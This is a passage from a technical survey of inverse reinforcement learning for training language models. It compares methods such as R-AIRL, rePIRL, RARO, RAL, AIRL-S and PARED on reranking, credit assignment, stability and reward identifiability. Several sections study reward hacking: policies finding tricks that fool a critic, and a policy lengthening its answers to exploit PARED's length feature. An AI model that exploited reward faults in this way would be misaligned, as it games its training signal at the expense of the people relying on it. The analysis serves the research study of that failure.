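The reward model did better at ranking finished solutions. Fanconi and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from the SFT policy and picked the one with the highest reward. This beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings (three models, three datasets and three levels of detail). However, a random pick is a weak baseline, because majority voting also uses all 16 answers and needs no reward model. The table shows the accuracy of a random pick (%) and each alternative's gain over it in percentage points.

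| | Random pick | Voting | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | +8.7 | +10.3 | +8.1 | +9.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | +15.6 | +11.3 | +8.3 | +11.1 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +5.9 | +6.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | +7.7 | +8.7 | +2.2 | +4.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | +7.5 | +7.0 | +4.1 | +0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | +7.6 | −0.2 | +4.4 | +3.2 |

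Voting beats the learned reward in 13 of these 18 comparisons. Weighting each vote by its reward beats plain voting in 15 of the 18, but by only 0.8 points on average.

The reward is more useful when there are few samples, because voting can't choose between two answers that disagree. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, using the dense reward to pick between two answers gained 6.4 points, while voting gained 0.3. With three samples, the gains were 9.4 and 7.5. With five or more, voting gained more than the reward.

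In reranking, no level of detail is best for every model and benchmark. The dense reward is best for Llama on GSM8K but nearly useless for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, where the sparse reward gains 7 points. Dense rewards therefore don't always give worse scores, even though they produce poor results in training. Reranking uses a score only once, whereas a policy can learn to exploit errors in the score over thousands of training steps.

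### Finding the wrong step

Only a detailed reward can show where a solution fails. To test whether the reward model could do this, Fanconi and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions and compared each error's position with the one the model's scores picked out. In the best case, the two positions were within seven tokens of each other 86.1% of the time.

The chance level for that result is high, at 56.0%, because seven tokens on either side make a window of 15, which covers a large part of a short solution. The reward model still closed about two-thirds of the gap between chance and a perfect score, so its token scores contain information about position.

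It is less certain that the reward model would find a policy's own mistakes as well as planted ones. Planted errors appear suddenly, as one wrong sign or number in an otherwise sound argument, and the model has trained on expert traces with inserted errors. A policy may instead misread the question or make an unjustified assumption, then reason correctly from there. In the first version's examples of real failures, the scores turned sharply negative at the first wrong step and mostly stayed low afterwards, but these are a few selected solutions and don't establish how often the model finds such mistakes.

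### Does averaging throw the steps away?

R-AIRL's policy update uses little of this information about position. It averages the token scores of a rollout into one reward, compares that reward with those of the other rollouts, and gives every token the same credit $A_g$. For a group of $G$ rollouts the update is

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_{g,t}\mid x, y_{g,1},\dots,y_{g,t-1}).$$

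Singh and colleagues point out that any update of this form only reweights whole outputs. An outcome reward with the right values would therefore produce the same update. Suppose the three lines of a failed solution score +1, −1 and −1, and the other rollouts average 0. Every line then gets −0.33 (before any rescaling), including the correct first line. Every line would also get −0.33 if the scores were −1, −1 and +1. The dense reward can still rank one failed solution above another, which a verifier's 0 or 1 can't, but the policy gets no signal about which line to change.

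*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same point for GRPO with outcome rewards, which gives every token in a rollout the same credit. Training can still reinforce the steps that matter, because good steps appear more often in successful rollouts, but it needs more rollouts to do so. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's credit into the token's own contribution and the sum of the other tokens' contributions. In a long solution, the second part is far larger and acts as noise.

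The first version of R-AIRL gave each token its own credit. Like PRIME, it added up the scores from that token onwards, discounting later ones. Fanconi and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 per token to score traces. With that factor, a score ten tokens later counts for 35% of its value, and one 50 tokens later for 0.5%, so a line that sets up a calculation much further on would get almost no credit for it. This version usually performed worse than SFT, but too much else changed between the two versions to attribute that to the token-level credit.

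*Beyond Imitation* (2025) instead takes a model trained by SFT and rewards each token according to how much more probable this model makes it than an earlier checkpoint did. In a published example, a wrong number gets a low reward while the rewards for the tokens around it barely change. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability, each extra token could only lower the total reward, and the policy would learn to stop early.

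More precise credit does not guarantee better training, though. Singh and colleagues isolated the part of an update that no reweighting of whole outputs could produce, and measured how well it lined up with the direction that would raise accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their reward from sampled continuations scored 0.84. A log-ratio of the kind PRIME uses scored −0.01, no better than token rewards in shuffled order. (They computed it from the policy itself and had not trained it on a verifier's verdicts as PRIME does.)

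In another experiment, they fitted a linear regression to the hidden states of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict the chance of success after each part of a solution, and used changes in the prediction as credit. Accuracy ended within a point of plain GRPO's after the same number of generated tokens, and 1.2 points below it after the same training time. This reward came from verified outcomes rather than demonstrations, so the result is only indirect evidence about R-AIRL, but it suggests that switching from averages to token-level credit would not automatically help.

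### AIRL-S and search

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, chose a middle course and scored reasoning steps. Their discriminator has the form used in the original AIRL, with the policy's own probability built in, so the reward for step $C_i$ of a solution to question $q$ is

$$r(C_i) = f(q, C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log\pi(C_i\mid q, C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}),$$

where $f$ is the learned network.

The method hardly needs an expert. In the main experiments, the reference solutions are the policy's own rollouts that reached the right answer. If the reference set contained exactly the current policy's correct rollouts, an ideal discriminator would give each step the reward

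$$\log\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid q, C_1,\dots,C_i)}{P(\text{right answer}\mid q)}.$$

This follows from Bayes' rule, because the frequency of a solution's beginning among correct rollouts, divided by its frequency among all rollouts, equals this ratio. If the policy normally solves a problem 25% of the time, a step that raises the chance to 50% gets a reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a step that lowers it from 25% to 5% gets −1.61. Math-Shepherd's soft labels measure the same chance of success by sampling continuations, whereas AIRL-S learns to estimate it. Such a reward spreads the verifier's correctness judgments over the steps, but contains no information about how an expert would have solved the problem.

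The policy trains on a mixture, with weight $\lambda$ on the step rewards and $1-\lambda$ on a binary outcome reward. Unlike R-AIRL, it gives each step its own credit. Jin and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and varied the weight (MBPP is a set of basic Python exercises):

| Weight $\lambda$ on step rewards | 0 (outcome reward only) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (step rewards only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
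| MATH-500 | 76.6 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 79.4 |
| AMC | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| MBPP | 81.6 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 80.7 |

Adding the step rewards let the policy solve 18 more of the 500 problems in MATH-500, which is the best evidence here that step-level credit can help a policy. The evidence for mixing the two rewards is weaker, since an equal mixture solved only four more problems than step rewards alone on MATH-500 and one more on AMC. Jin and colleagues average their main results over three runs, but every score on the two mathematics sets matches a whole number of problems, which suggests that they repeated the test and not the training.

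Step scores are useful in search because a search has to rank unfinished solutions, which an outcome reward can't easily do. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps only the best. Monte Carlo tree search also goes back to promising earlier steps and tries other continuations. To choose the final answer, Jin and colleagues score each solution by its worst step and add up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer.

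They tested this on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that was not used to train the reward model. With tree search, Phi-4 solved one more AIME problem, two more AMC problems and five more MATH-500 problems using their reward model than using the best of three other PRMs. With beam search, their reward model tied on AIME and led by one problem on AMC and three on MATH-500. These margins are small, but two of the other PRMs were trained on step labels, which AIRL-S does not use.

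## What makes the loop hard to run on large models?

In the IRL loop, the policy and the reward model each learn from the other's output, so a fault in one soon affects both. Longer outputs and larger models make such faults more likely or harder to prevent, and most remedies come from trial and error.

### Importance weights on long outputs

rePIRL's importance weights become extreme on long texts, even when the rollouts differ very little per token. If two rollouts of 1,000 tokens have equal total rewards and average log-probabilities of −0.30 and −0.31 per token, the less likely one gets $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times the weight of the other. The reward model then learns almost nothing from the more likely one. At 10,000 tokens, the same gap per token would give a ratio of about $10^{43}$.

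Differences in length matter even more. At an average log-probability of −0.30 per token, 100 extra tokens multiply a rollout's weight by $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$, unless its total reward is 30 points lower. Wu and colleagues also normalise the weights over a batch that mixes different problems, so one long failed solution can outweigh the failed solutions to all the other problems.

Their log-space softmax prevents the overflow that occurs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at about $e^{89}$, but the two rollouts in the example still get 0.005% and 99.995% of the weight.

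The imbalance would disappear if the policy gave every output a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, but rePIRL does not train its policy toward that distribution. The weights correspond to an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1, but the coefficient in training is 0.001. The policy also learns from the verifier's reward, which counts 10 to 20 times as much as the learned reward.

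To test whether the weights help, Wu and colleagues compared rePIRL with a version that replaces them with extra policy updates in each round. More updates should bring the policy closer to the optimum, where weights are unnecessary. rePIRL did better on all the mathematics benchmarks, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the correction. But the other version both removes the weights and adds updates, and the extra updates give the policy more time to exploit errors in the reward. A run without weights and with the usual number of updates would isolate the effect of the weights. The weights may also help for a reason outside the theory, because they are highest for failures that the reward model overrates or that the policy rarely generates.

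Other methods avoid the problem by not estimating the partition function. RAL and R-AIRL train classifiers, and RARO rewards its critic for correct verdicts. RARO and RAL could not easily use importance weights, because the probability of a final answer is a sum over every possible reasoning trace. Another option is to divide the exponent by the rollout length. This cuts the ratio in the example from 22,000 to 1.01, but the result no longer estimates the likelihood gradient.

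### Too strong or too weak

A policy learns from differences between the rewards of its rollouts. If RARO's critic picks out the expert's answer every time, all 16 rollouts for a problem earn 0. If it always declares a tie, they all earn 0.6. Either way, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

RAL's judge gives probabilities, so exact ties are rare. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0.001 and 0.002 have the same effect as 0 and 1. When the judge is almost certain that every rollout came from the policy, the policy may learn from meaningless differences.

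A reward model that is too weak gives noisy rewards that the policy can easily exploit. Fanconi and colleagues warn that this happens with only one reward update per policy update. In R-AIRL, they trained the discriminator alone for 250 steps and then updated it three times for every policy update. They also limited the size of each token's reward, but this made no clear difference. A 3-billion-parameter Llama policy solved 58% of GSM8K problems with no limit and between 52% and 58% with various limits.

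Bou and colleagues take the opposite precaution by limiting the judge's training. Their update gate skips the judge's updates while the running average of the judge's accuracy is above 90% for multiplication or 75% for the other tasks. To keep the judge from falling too far behind, the gate skips at most 20 or 50 updates in a row.

rePIRL's reward model learns more slowly than its policy, as the convergence proofs require. In RAL and R-AIRL, the reward model has the higher learning rate, by a factor of between 1.5 and 10. Learning rates for different models and losses aren't strictly comparable, but these settings do not follow the theory.

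The discriminator's accuracy is also hard to interpret. An accuracy of 50% can mean that the policy now writes like the expert or that the discriminator has stopped working, and the two cases can look the same without a separate measure of quality. On multiplication, the accuracy of RAL's judge approached 50% while its scores still favoured answers closer to the right number, which suggests that the policy had improved.

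### Forgetting old tricks

Suppose poems ending in a question fool the critic. The critic learns to recognise them, so the policy switches to rhyming couplets, which still fool it. If the critic then trains only on couplets, it may forget what it learned about questions, and the policy can go back to using them.

Cai and colleagues observed this kind of cycling in RARO. To counter it, they draw half of the critic's training comparisons from a replay buffer that stores all the policy's past answers. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic output ties by default, and the policy stopped improving.

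They also removed the other components one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| No pairwise comparison (one answer at a time) | 36.9% |
| No reasoning before the verdict | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |
| Starting model | 29.6% |

Without the buffer, RARO improved on the starting model by only half as much. The choice of test problems alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points, and differences between training runs would add to that. The two smallest drops could therefore easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the drops of more than 5 points. The policy's reward also varied much more during training without the pairwise comparison, which is further evidence that the comparison helps.

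The tie option can backfire, as it did in the run without critic reasoning, where the critic ended up declaring only ties. A critic that cannot tell the answers apart does best by declaring a tie every time. Because it learns by reinforcement from its own verdicts, once it always declares a tie, it gets no training signal about when another verdict would be right.

RAL's judge doesn't reason before its verdict either, yet it learned well. One likely reason is that it trains by ordinary classification, which gives it the right label for every example, whatever it predicted. The exact reward for a tie seems to matter little in RARO. When the critic's tie reward was set between 0.52 and 0.60, accuracy on validation problems stayed between 40.7% and 42.0%.

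For the grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues also added a replay buffer to RAL. Each judge update uses 2,048 current examples and 1,024 replayed from the last 500 batches. The update gate ignores the replayed examples. Otherwise, a judge that easily recognised old tricks would seem too strong, and the gate would stop it from learning about new ones.

They also smoothed the reward by keeping two copies of the judge, one that learns from the examples and one that scores the policy's abstracts. After each update, the scoring copy's weights move 0.5% of the way towards the learning copy's, so half of any change takes about 138 updates to reach the scoring copy. The reward therefore changes gradually, even if the learning copy has just changed too much in response to a new trick.

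The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered during training. Its accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high, so it had not forgotten the policy's old tricks, but the policy kept finding new ones. The share of language-model evaluators that the policy fooled still rose and fell between checkpoints. Bou and colleagues describe no run without replay or averaging, so the contribution of each is unknown.

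RARO's replay buffer didn't prevent oscillation on poetry either. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the rewards of both policy and critic swung up and down, as did the policy's scores on held-out prompts, although those scores improved overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of this oscillation could reflect real ambiguity in the task, such as several poetic styles that are equally good. Even so, the result depends on when training stops. They used GPT-5's scores to choose the poetry checkpoint, so even a method without a verifier relied on an outside judge for that choice.

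### When the policy becomes as good as the expert

The standard loop lowers the scores of the policy's rollouts even when they are as good as the expert's solutions, so rePIRL counts correct rollouts as additional expert data. Without this change, the 3-billion-parameter policy lost 1.8 points, but most of that loss comes from two AIME problems, and the policy did better on Minerva Math (31.6% against 27.2%). There is also little evidence that the change makes training more stable, because Wu and colleagues' published training curves compare rePIRL with other algorithms, not with a version that lacks the change.

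R-AIRL provides stronger evidence for the same idea. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy solved 31% of GSM8K problems when Fanconi and colleagues counted every rollout as a negative example, and 56% when they counted rollouts that reached the expert's answer as positive. The margins of error were about 2 points.

Both versions need a way to recognise a correct answer, so neither would work for poems or grant abstracts. If a verifier is available, multiplying the discriminator's score by the verifier's output, as Damani and colleagues do, also limits the damage from a bad discriminator.

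### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards whatever scored well, so a policy's outputs tend to become more alike. In the loop, this also narrows the reward model's training data, because the policy supplies the negative examples. If every rollout for a problem is the same, the policy also has no differences in reward to learn from.

Wu and colleagues used the policy's entropy to track this loss while training the 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The entropy fell from about 0.80 to 0.11 over two passes through the data. If these figures are averages per token, as is usual, the policy went from the equivalent of 2.2 to 1.1 equally likely choices for each token.

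The policy's entropy fell from 0.80 to 0.11 under rePIRL, but the learned reward doesn't seem to be the cause, because RLOO with the verifier's reward alone ended at 0.12. Intuitor, which rewards a model for its own confidence, ended at 0.028. rePIRL preserved no more variety than RLOO did, although Wu and colleagues say it keeps the policy from becoming too deterministic. Its entropy bonus is probably too small to make much difference. With a coefficient of 0.001, the whole fall in entropy lowers the policy's reward by about 0.0007, while a correct solution adds 1.

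Entropy per token is also a poor guide to variety in content. Even at 0.11 per token, a policy can write a 1,000-token solution in an enormous number of ways that may all use the same method. Similarly, the 125 abstracts about oysters that RAL's policy wrote for a frozen judge differed in wording. To detect this kind of collapse, Bou and colleagues converted abstracts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the average distance between them.

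### Time and memory

Most versions of the loop train two models instead of one. On mathematics, training the 3-billion-parameter policy took 13.3 hours with rePIRL, 48% longer than the 9 hours it took with RLOO. PRIME, which also trains a second model, took 14.6 hours.

The main comparison gave rePIRL and RLOO the same number of passes over the data, but rePIRL took 4.3 hours longer. RLOO could have used that time for more training, and even without it, the two 3-billion-parameter policies scored within one mathematics problem of each other. The 4.3 hours also don't include generating 28,000 solutions with Claude. The extra time is easier to justify for the 4-billion-parameter policy, where rePIRL's lead was larger, or if the reward model will be useful again later.

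RARO saves memory by using one model as both policy and critic. Its training steps took 310 seconds on Countdown and 330 on DeepMath, which is 15% and 32% longer than the 270 and 250 seconds for training with a verifier.

The larger difficulty is the number of training steps. On Countdown, RARO needed more steps than training with a verifier to reach similar accuracy, because a verifier gives correct feedback from the first step, while the critic must first learn to judge. Cai and colleagues suggest training the critic in advance to shorten this phase.

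Sharing one model between the policy and critic also lets engineers adjust the balance between them by changing the weights of their losses, without coordinating two training runs. But every update to the critic changes the policy too. Learning to compare answers might make the policy better at producing them, but the run with separate models scored only 1.9 points lower, so any such benefit was probably small.

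Fanconi and colleagues keep two models in R-AIRL, but they store each weight in 4 bits and train only small added matrices, so each experiment fits on a single GPU. They still list the heavier computation as a limitation.

RAL, by contrast, uses the largest judge relative to its policy, up to 19 times the policy's size. The computation stays manageable because the judge reads only the final answer and writes a single token. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a 32-billion-parameter judge reading 100 tokens does about as much work as a 1.7-billion-parameter policy processing 1,900 tokens, and the policy's reasoning can be longer than that.

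Memory use is harder to reduce. Full training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 510 gigabytes for the judge and 27 for the policy, not counting memory for the texts. Engineers can discard the judge after training, so it adds no memory or compute when the policy is used.

### The scale reached so far

The largest run published by October 2026 appears to be RAL's experiment with grant abstracts. Its judge is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token but needs all 235 billion in memory. The table compares this run with other large runs and with those that allowed the longest outputs.

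| Run | Policy | Reward model | Output limit in training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rePIRL, mathematics and programming | 4B | 4B | 3,000 |
| RARO, DeepMath and poetry | 7B | Same model as the policy | 2,048 for reasoning |
| RAL, chemical formulae | 8B | 32B | 4,096 |
| RAL, Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 32B | 8,192 |
| RAL, grant abstracts | 32B | 235B | 5,120, including the prompt |

R-AIRL's largest policy had 8 billion parameters. The grant experiment limited the policy's reasoning to 1,536 tokens, so the largest model did not have the longest reasoning traces. None of these runs combined a large policy with reasoning of tens of thousands of tokens.

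Larger policies have not always done better, though the loop may not be the cause. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy fell from 54.4% with 1.5 billion parameters to 49.7% with 3 billion. Accuracy fell by nearly as much when training used a verifier instead, from 57.7% to 53.5%. In both cases, the larger model improved at first and then got worse as training continued. Cai and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns when generating rollouts and those calculated during training.

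The size of the judge may be a more lasting obstacle. RAL needed a judge larger than its policy to match the verifier, but a company training its strongest model has no larger model. Bou and colleagues suggest that a better starting point or specialised pretraining could make smaller judges good enough, but have tested neither. Another option is to let the judge reason before each verdict, as RARO's critic does, but this requires generating many more tokens.

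## What has the learned reward captured?

Even when training runs smoothly, the learned reward may differ from the one the expert was following. Some differences are harmless because they never affect what the policy writes. Others matter a great deal, for instance if the reward model gives higher scores to longer responses or rewards a mistake the expert kept making as if it were a preference.

### Moving reward from one token to another

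In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which additions to a reward are harmless, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. Engineers often add small rewards for progress to speed up training, and these can backfire. One simulated cyclist earned a reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles near the start, because moving away again cost nothing. The remedy is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to reward the change in potential at each step:

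$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), riding in a circle earns nothing extra. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and that no other kind of added reward does so in every environment.

In text generation, the potentials cancel along an output, leaving only the first and last. If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished output, shaping changes an output's total reward by $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every answer to the prompt $x$. The maximum-entropy model depends only on differences between total rewards, so shaping doesn't change its policy.

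The converse also holds for text, because each partial text can be reached in only one way. If two sets of token scores give every answer the same total, up to a constant for each prompt, they differ by some potential. Even unlimited demonstrations therefore cannot determine how an answer's reward is divided among its tokens.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, "a c", "a d" and "b", where each letter is one token. Their total rewards are 3, 1 and 2, respectively. Many sets of token scores produce these totals, including the following three.

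| Token | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| c, after a | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| d, after a | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy, all three sets of scores produce the same policy: 67% "a c", 9% "a d" and 24% "b". The reward of 3 for "a c" can be split between its tokens as (3, 0), (1, 2) or (0, 3), as long as the score of "d" changes to keep the total for "a d" at 1. But anyone using the scores to find weak steps would reach opposite conclusions, because "a" scores higher than "b" in Scores 1 and lower in the other two sets. In every case, the policy starts with "a" about three times as often as with "b". Only the 2-point gap between "c" and "d" is the same in all three sets, because both tokens complete an answer that starts with "a".

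How the total is divided among tokens matters when a method does something other than add up the scores. A search that keeps only the best first token would keep "a" under Scores 1 and "b" under the others. With a discount factor of 0.9, the split (3, 0) is worth 3 and the split (0, 3) only 2.7. Averaging, which both rePIRL and R-AIRL do, causes a different problem. Adding 30 points to every answer's total doesn't change how the answers rank by sum, but it raises the average score of a 300-token answer by 0.1 and that of a 3,000-token answer by only 0.01, which favors short answers.

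R-AIRL determines how the reward is divided among tokens, unlike rePIRL's likelihood, because its token classifier has a single best score for each token. That score changes with the policy, however.

### Would a reward for states alone help?

The refinement of AIRL tries to separate out a transferable reward by splitting the learned function into two parts, $f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. The reward $g$ depends only on the state, and the potential $h$ absorbs any shaping. In robotics, restricting $g$ to a single state helps keep shaping out of it, because a change in potential depends on two states and usually can't be written as a function of one.

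In text generation, restricting the reward to states does not rule out any reward function, because each state contains the previous state and the token just chosen. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, the state "The color of the sky is" contains both "The color of the sky" and the choice of "is". Any score for a token can therefore be rewritten as a score for the text it produces, and so can any change in potential.

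AIRL's proof fails for the same reason. It requires that a chain of links connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if a single earlier state can lead to both in one step. Two texts are linked only if they are identical except for their last token. The restriction was mainly meant to produce rewards that still work when the environment behaves differently. That purpose also disappears here, because appending a token always has the same effect.

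Scoring only the finished answer, as RARO and RAL do, avoids the question of division altogether, though the constant for each prompt stays unknown.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the only goal is to copy the expert's behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe economists who face the same ambiguity but have the harder goal of predicting choices under untried government policies, such as a much lower Danish tax on new cars. Someone who reuses a learned reward with a new policy or on new prompts faces a similar problem.

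### Mistakes or preferences?

Suppose an expert's solutions often leave out the units. The expert may think units are unnecessary or may keep forgetting them, and the solutions look the same either way.

Armstrong and Mindermann made this argument general in 2018, in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into actions. Any behaviour then has several explanations:

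- The planner is perfect, and the reward is for doing exactly what the agent did.
- The planner always picks the worst action, and the reward is the negative of the first one.
- The planner ignores rewards and follows fixed habits, and the reward is zero for everything.

All these pairs predict the same actions, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more demonstrations. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because each of the three takes hardly more information to describe than the behaviour itself, and a realistic account of a person's goals and biases is probably more complicated than any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions that can't be learned from observing behaviour.

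Kokotajlo disputed the step about simplicity in a 2019 reply, arguing that Occam's razor may be sufficient. The proof does not rule this out, because it compares description lengths only up to a constant that depends on the language used. In some languages, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. But choosing such a language would be the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is needed.

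In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues took a more practical approach and tried to learn the planner from data. In simulations, learning the planner inferred rewards better than assuming the wrong biases for the agent. However, they had to replace an exact planner with an approximate neural one, which reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it.

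The usual assumption that the expert is near-optimal works when mistakes are occasional. In the earlier example with two answers, the expert picks one of them 70% of the time, and the learned reward scores it 0.85 points higher. That ranking is right if the other 30% of choices are mistakes, but if the 70% are the mistakes, the reward favours the wrong answer by the same margin, and more data would only reduce the uncertainty around that wrong reward.

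### Learning from several imperfect experts

A near-optimal expert may by definition fall slightly short of the best policy, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, turn this allowance into a method. They give each demonstrator $k$ its own limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far it may fall short, and keep every reward that respects all the limits:

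$$\mathcal{R} = \Big\{\, r \;:\; \max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k \Big\}$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this feasible set. A constant reward always stays in the set, so to avoid choosing that reward, Kim and colleagues select the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be much worse, such as the original base model.

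No demonstrator has to be good at the whole task, provided that together they cover it. In one test, each demonstrator crossed a 20 × 20 grid knowing only one of 20 shortcuts between distant squares. The best route under the learned reward fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator, but by only 0.043 with 20. Under maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

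The language-model test is similar. The task is to solve an arithmetic problem by calling up to five tools in sequence, for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five demonstrators can use only one tool and writes a dummy call in place of the other four. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model on these demonstrations and checked how often it scored the correct sequence above a nearly correct one. It did so 70.2% of the time on average, and the rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. The rate for maximum-entropy IRL was 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

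The low figure makes sense. With all five demonstrators, four out of five calls for any tool are wrong, so a method that treats frequent behaviour as good will learn to prefer the dummy call. Real experts' mistakes are harder to separate from their skills, though. Kim and colleagues also did not train a policy on the learned reward in this test.

The method also needs the limits $\varepsilon_k$. If these are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. Either way, information about the experts' quality has to come from outside the demonstrations, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

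### A reward with eight named features

A reward model can also go wrong by learning a shortcut, even when the expert is excellent. This is easiest to see in PARED, the eight-feature method of Wiliński and colleagues. Its features are a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the proportions of five topics, and the length in tokens divided by 2,048. The discriminator is a logistic regression on 44 terms: these features, their squares and the products of each pair. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the expert wrote the answer.

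The discriminator can detect only these terms. If their averages are the same for expert and policy answers, its optimal output is the same score for every answer, even if the policy's facts are all wrong and the Gemma model fails to detect the errors.

GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, answering 2,000 prompts once for adults and once for children. Each audience has its own discriminator, and a single policy learns to write for both. In the reranking experiment, the policy answers came from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, and the discriminators scored the expert answer higher 87.5% of the time overall. In a control experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, with and without the expert instructions, and the figure fell to 67.6%. Chance is 50%, so more than half of the advantage over guessing disappeared. Much of what the discriminators detected may therefore have been the difference between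 the two models' writing, although GPT-5.1's ordinary answers may also have been nearly as good as its expert ones.

### The length shortcut

The fitted coefficients show that a policy could exploit the reward by writing longer answers. Length has a coefficient of +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and squared length has one of +2.75 for adults and +0.88 for children. The products of length with the helpfulness and harmlessness scores make extra length count for less in a helpful answer and for more in a harmless one. If an adult answer scores 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, lengthening it from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.8 to the log-odds that the expert wrote it, ignoring the topics. That is enough to raise the probability from 50% to 94%.

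Those are the average lengths at the start and end of the frozen-reward training mentioned earlier. By the end, the discriminator scored a random policy answer above a random expert answer about 92% of the time. When a policy's answers score as more expert-like than the expert's own, training has exploited a fault in the reward. Checking for this requires some held-out demonstrations but no human judgement.

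Refitting the discriminator on recent policy answers during training largely solved the problem. Average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the discriminator ended with accuracy close to chance. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the policies' answers with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B model. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy, excluding ties.

| Starting policy and features | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
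|---|---|---|
| SFT, all eight features | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| SFT, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model, all eight features | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Once length was removed, refitting made almost no difference, so an engineer who knows about the shortcut can delete it instead of refitting. Refitting also works against shortcuts nobody has named, as long as the features can capture them. For the policy that started from the original model, removing length appears to have helped more than refitting did. But the results with and without length are harder to compare with each other than the two columns are, because they come from separate rounds of judging.

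### Did the demonstrations teach the right weights?

Two of PARED's features, helpfulness and harmlessness, are already quality scores from another model, so the policy might improve without learning anything from the demonstrations about how to weigh them. Wiliński and colleagues tested this by training policies on the plain average of the two scores. The figures are again the percentage of comparisons won against the original model.

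| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| Average of the two scores | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 51.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SFT, then average of the two scores | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 |

For Qwen, the weights learned from demonstrations helped only after SFT, where PARED beat the plain average by 12 points. Without SFT, PARED did no better than the plain average and worse than SFT alone. For Gemma, PARED did worse than the plain average, by 14 points after SFT and by 17 without it.

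With only 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than SFT on Qwen. It won 64.6% of comparisons on its own and 65.5% after SFT, while SFT alone won 57.9%. On a second set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED won 71.7% on its own and 66.6% after SFT, while SFT alone won 56.1%.

It is also unclear what improved when PARED followed SFT. For Qwen, the win rate rose from 79.0% to 85.8%, but a measure of the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations also rose, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. That distance should have fallen if the policy had become more like the expert. Most of the change in the individual features that Wiliński and colleagues report was in length. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the judge's preference for longer or differently styled answers, a possibility they acknowledge. When PARED was used without SFT first, the distance fell by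 69%.

### Leaving correctness to a verifier
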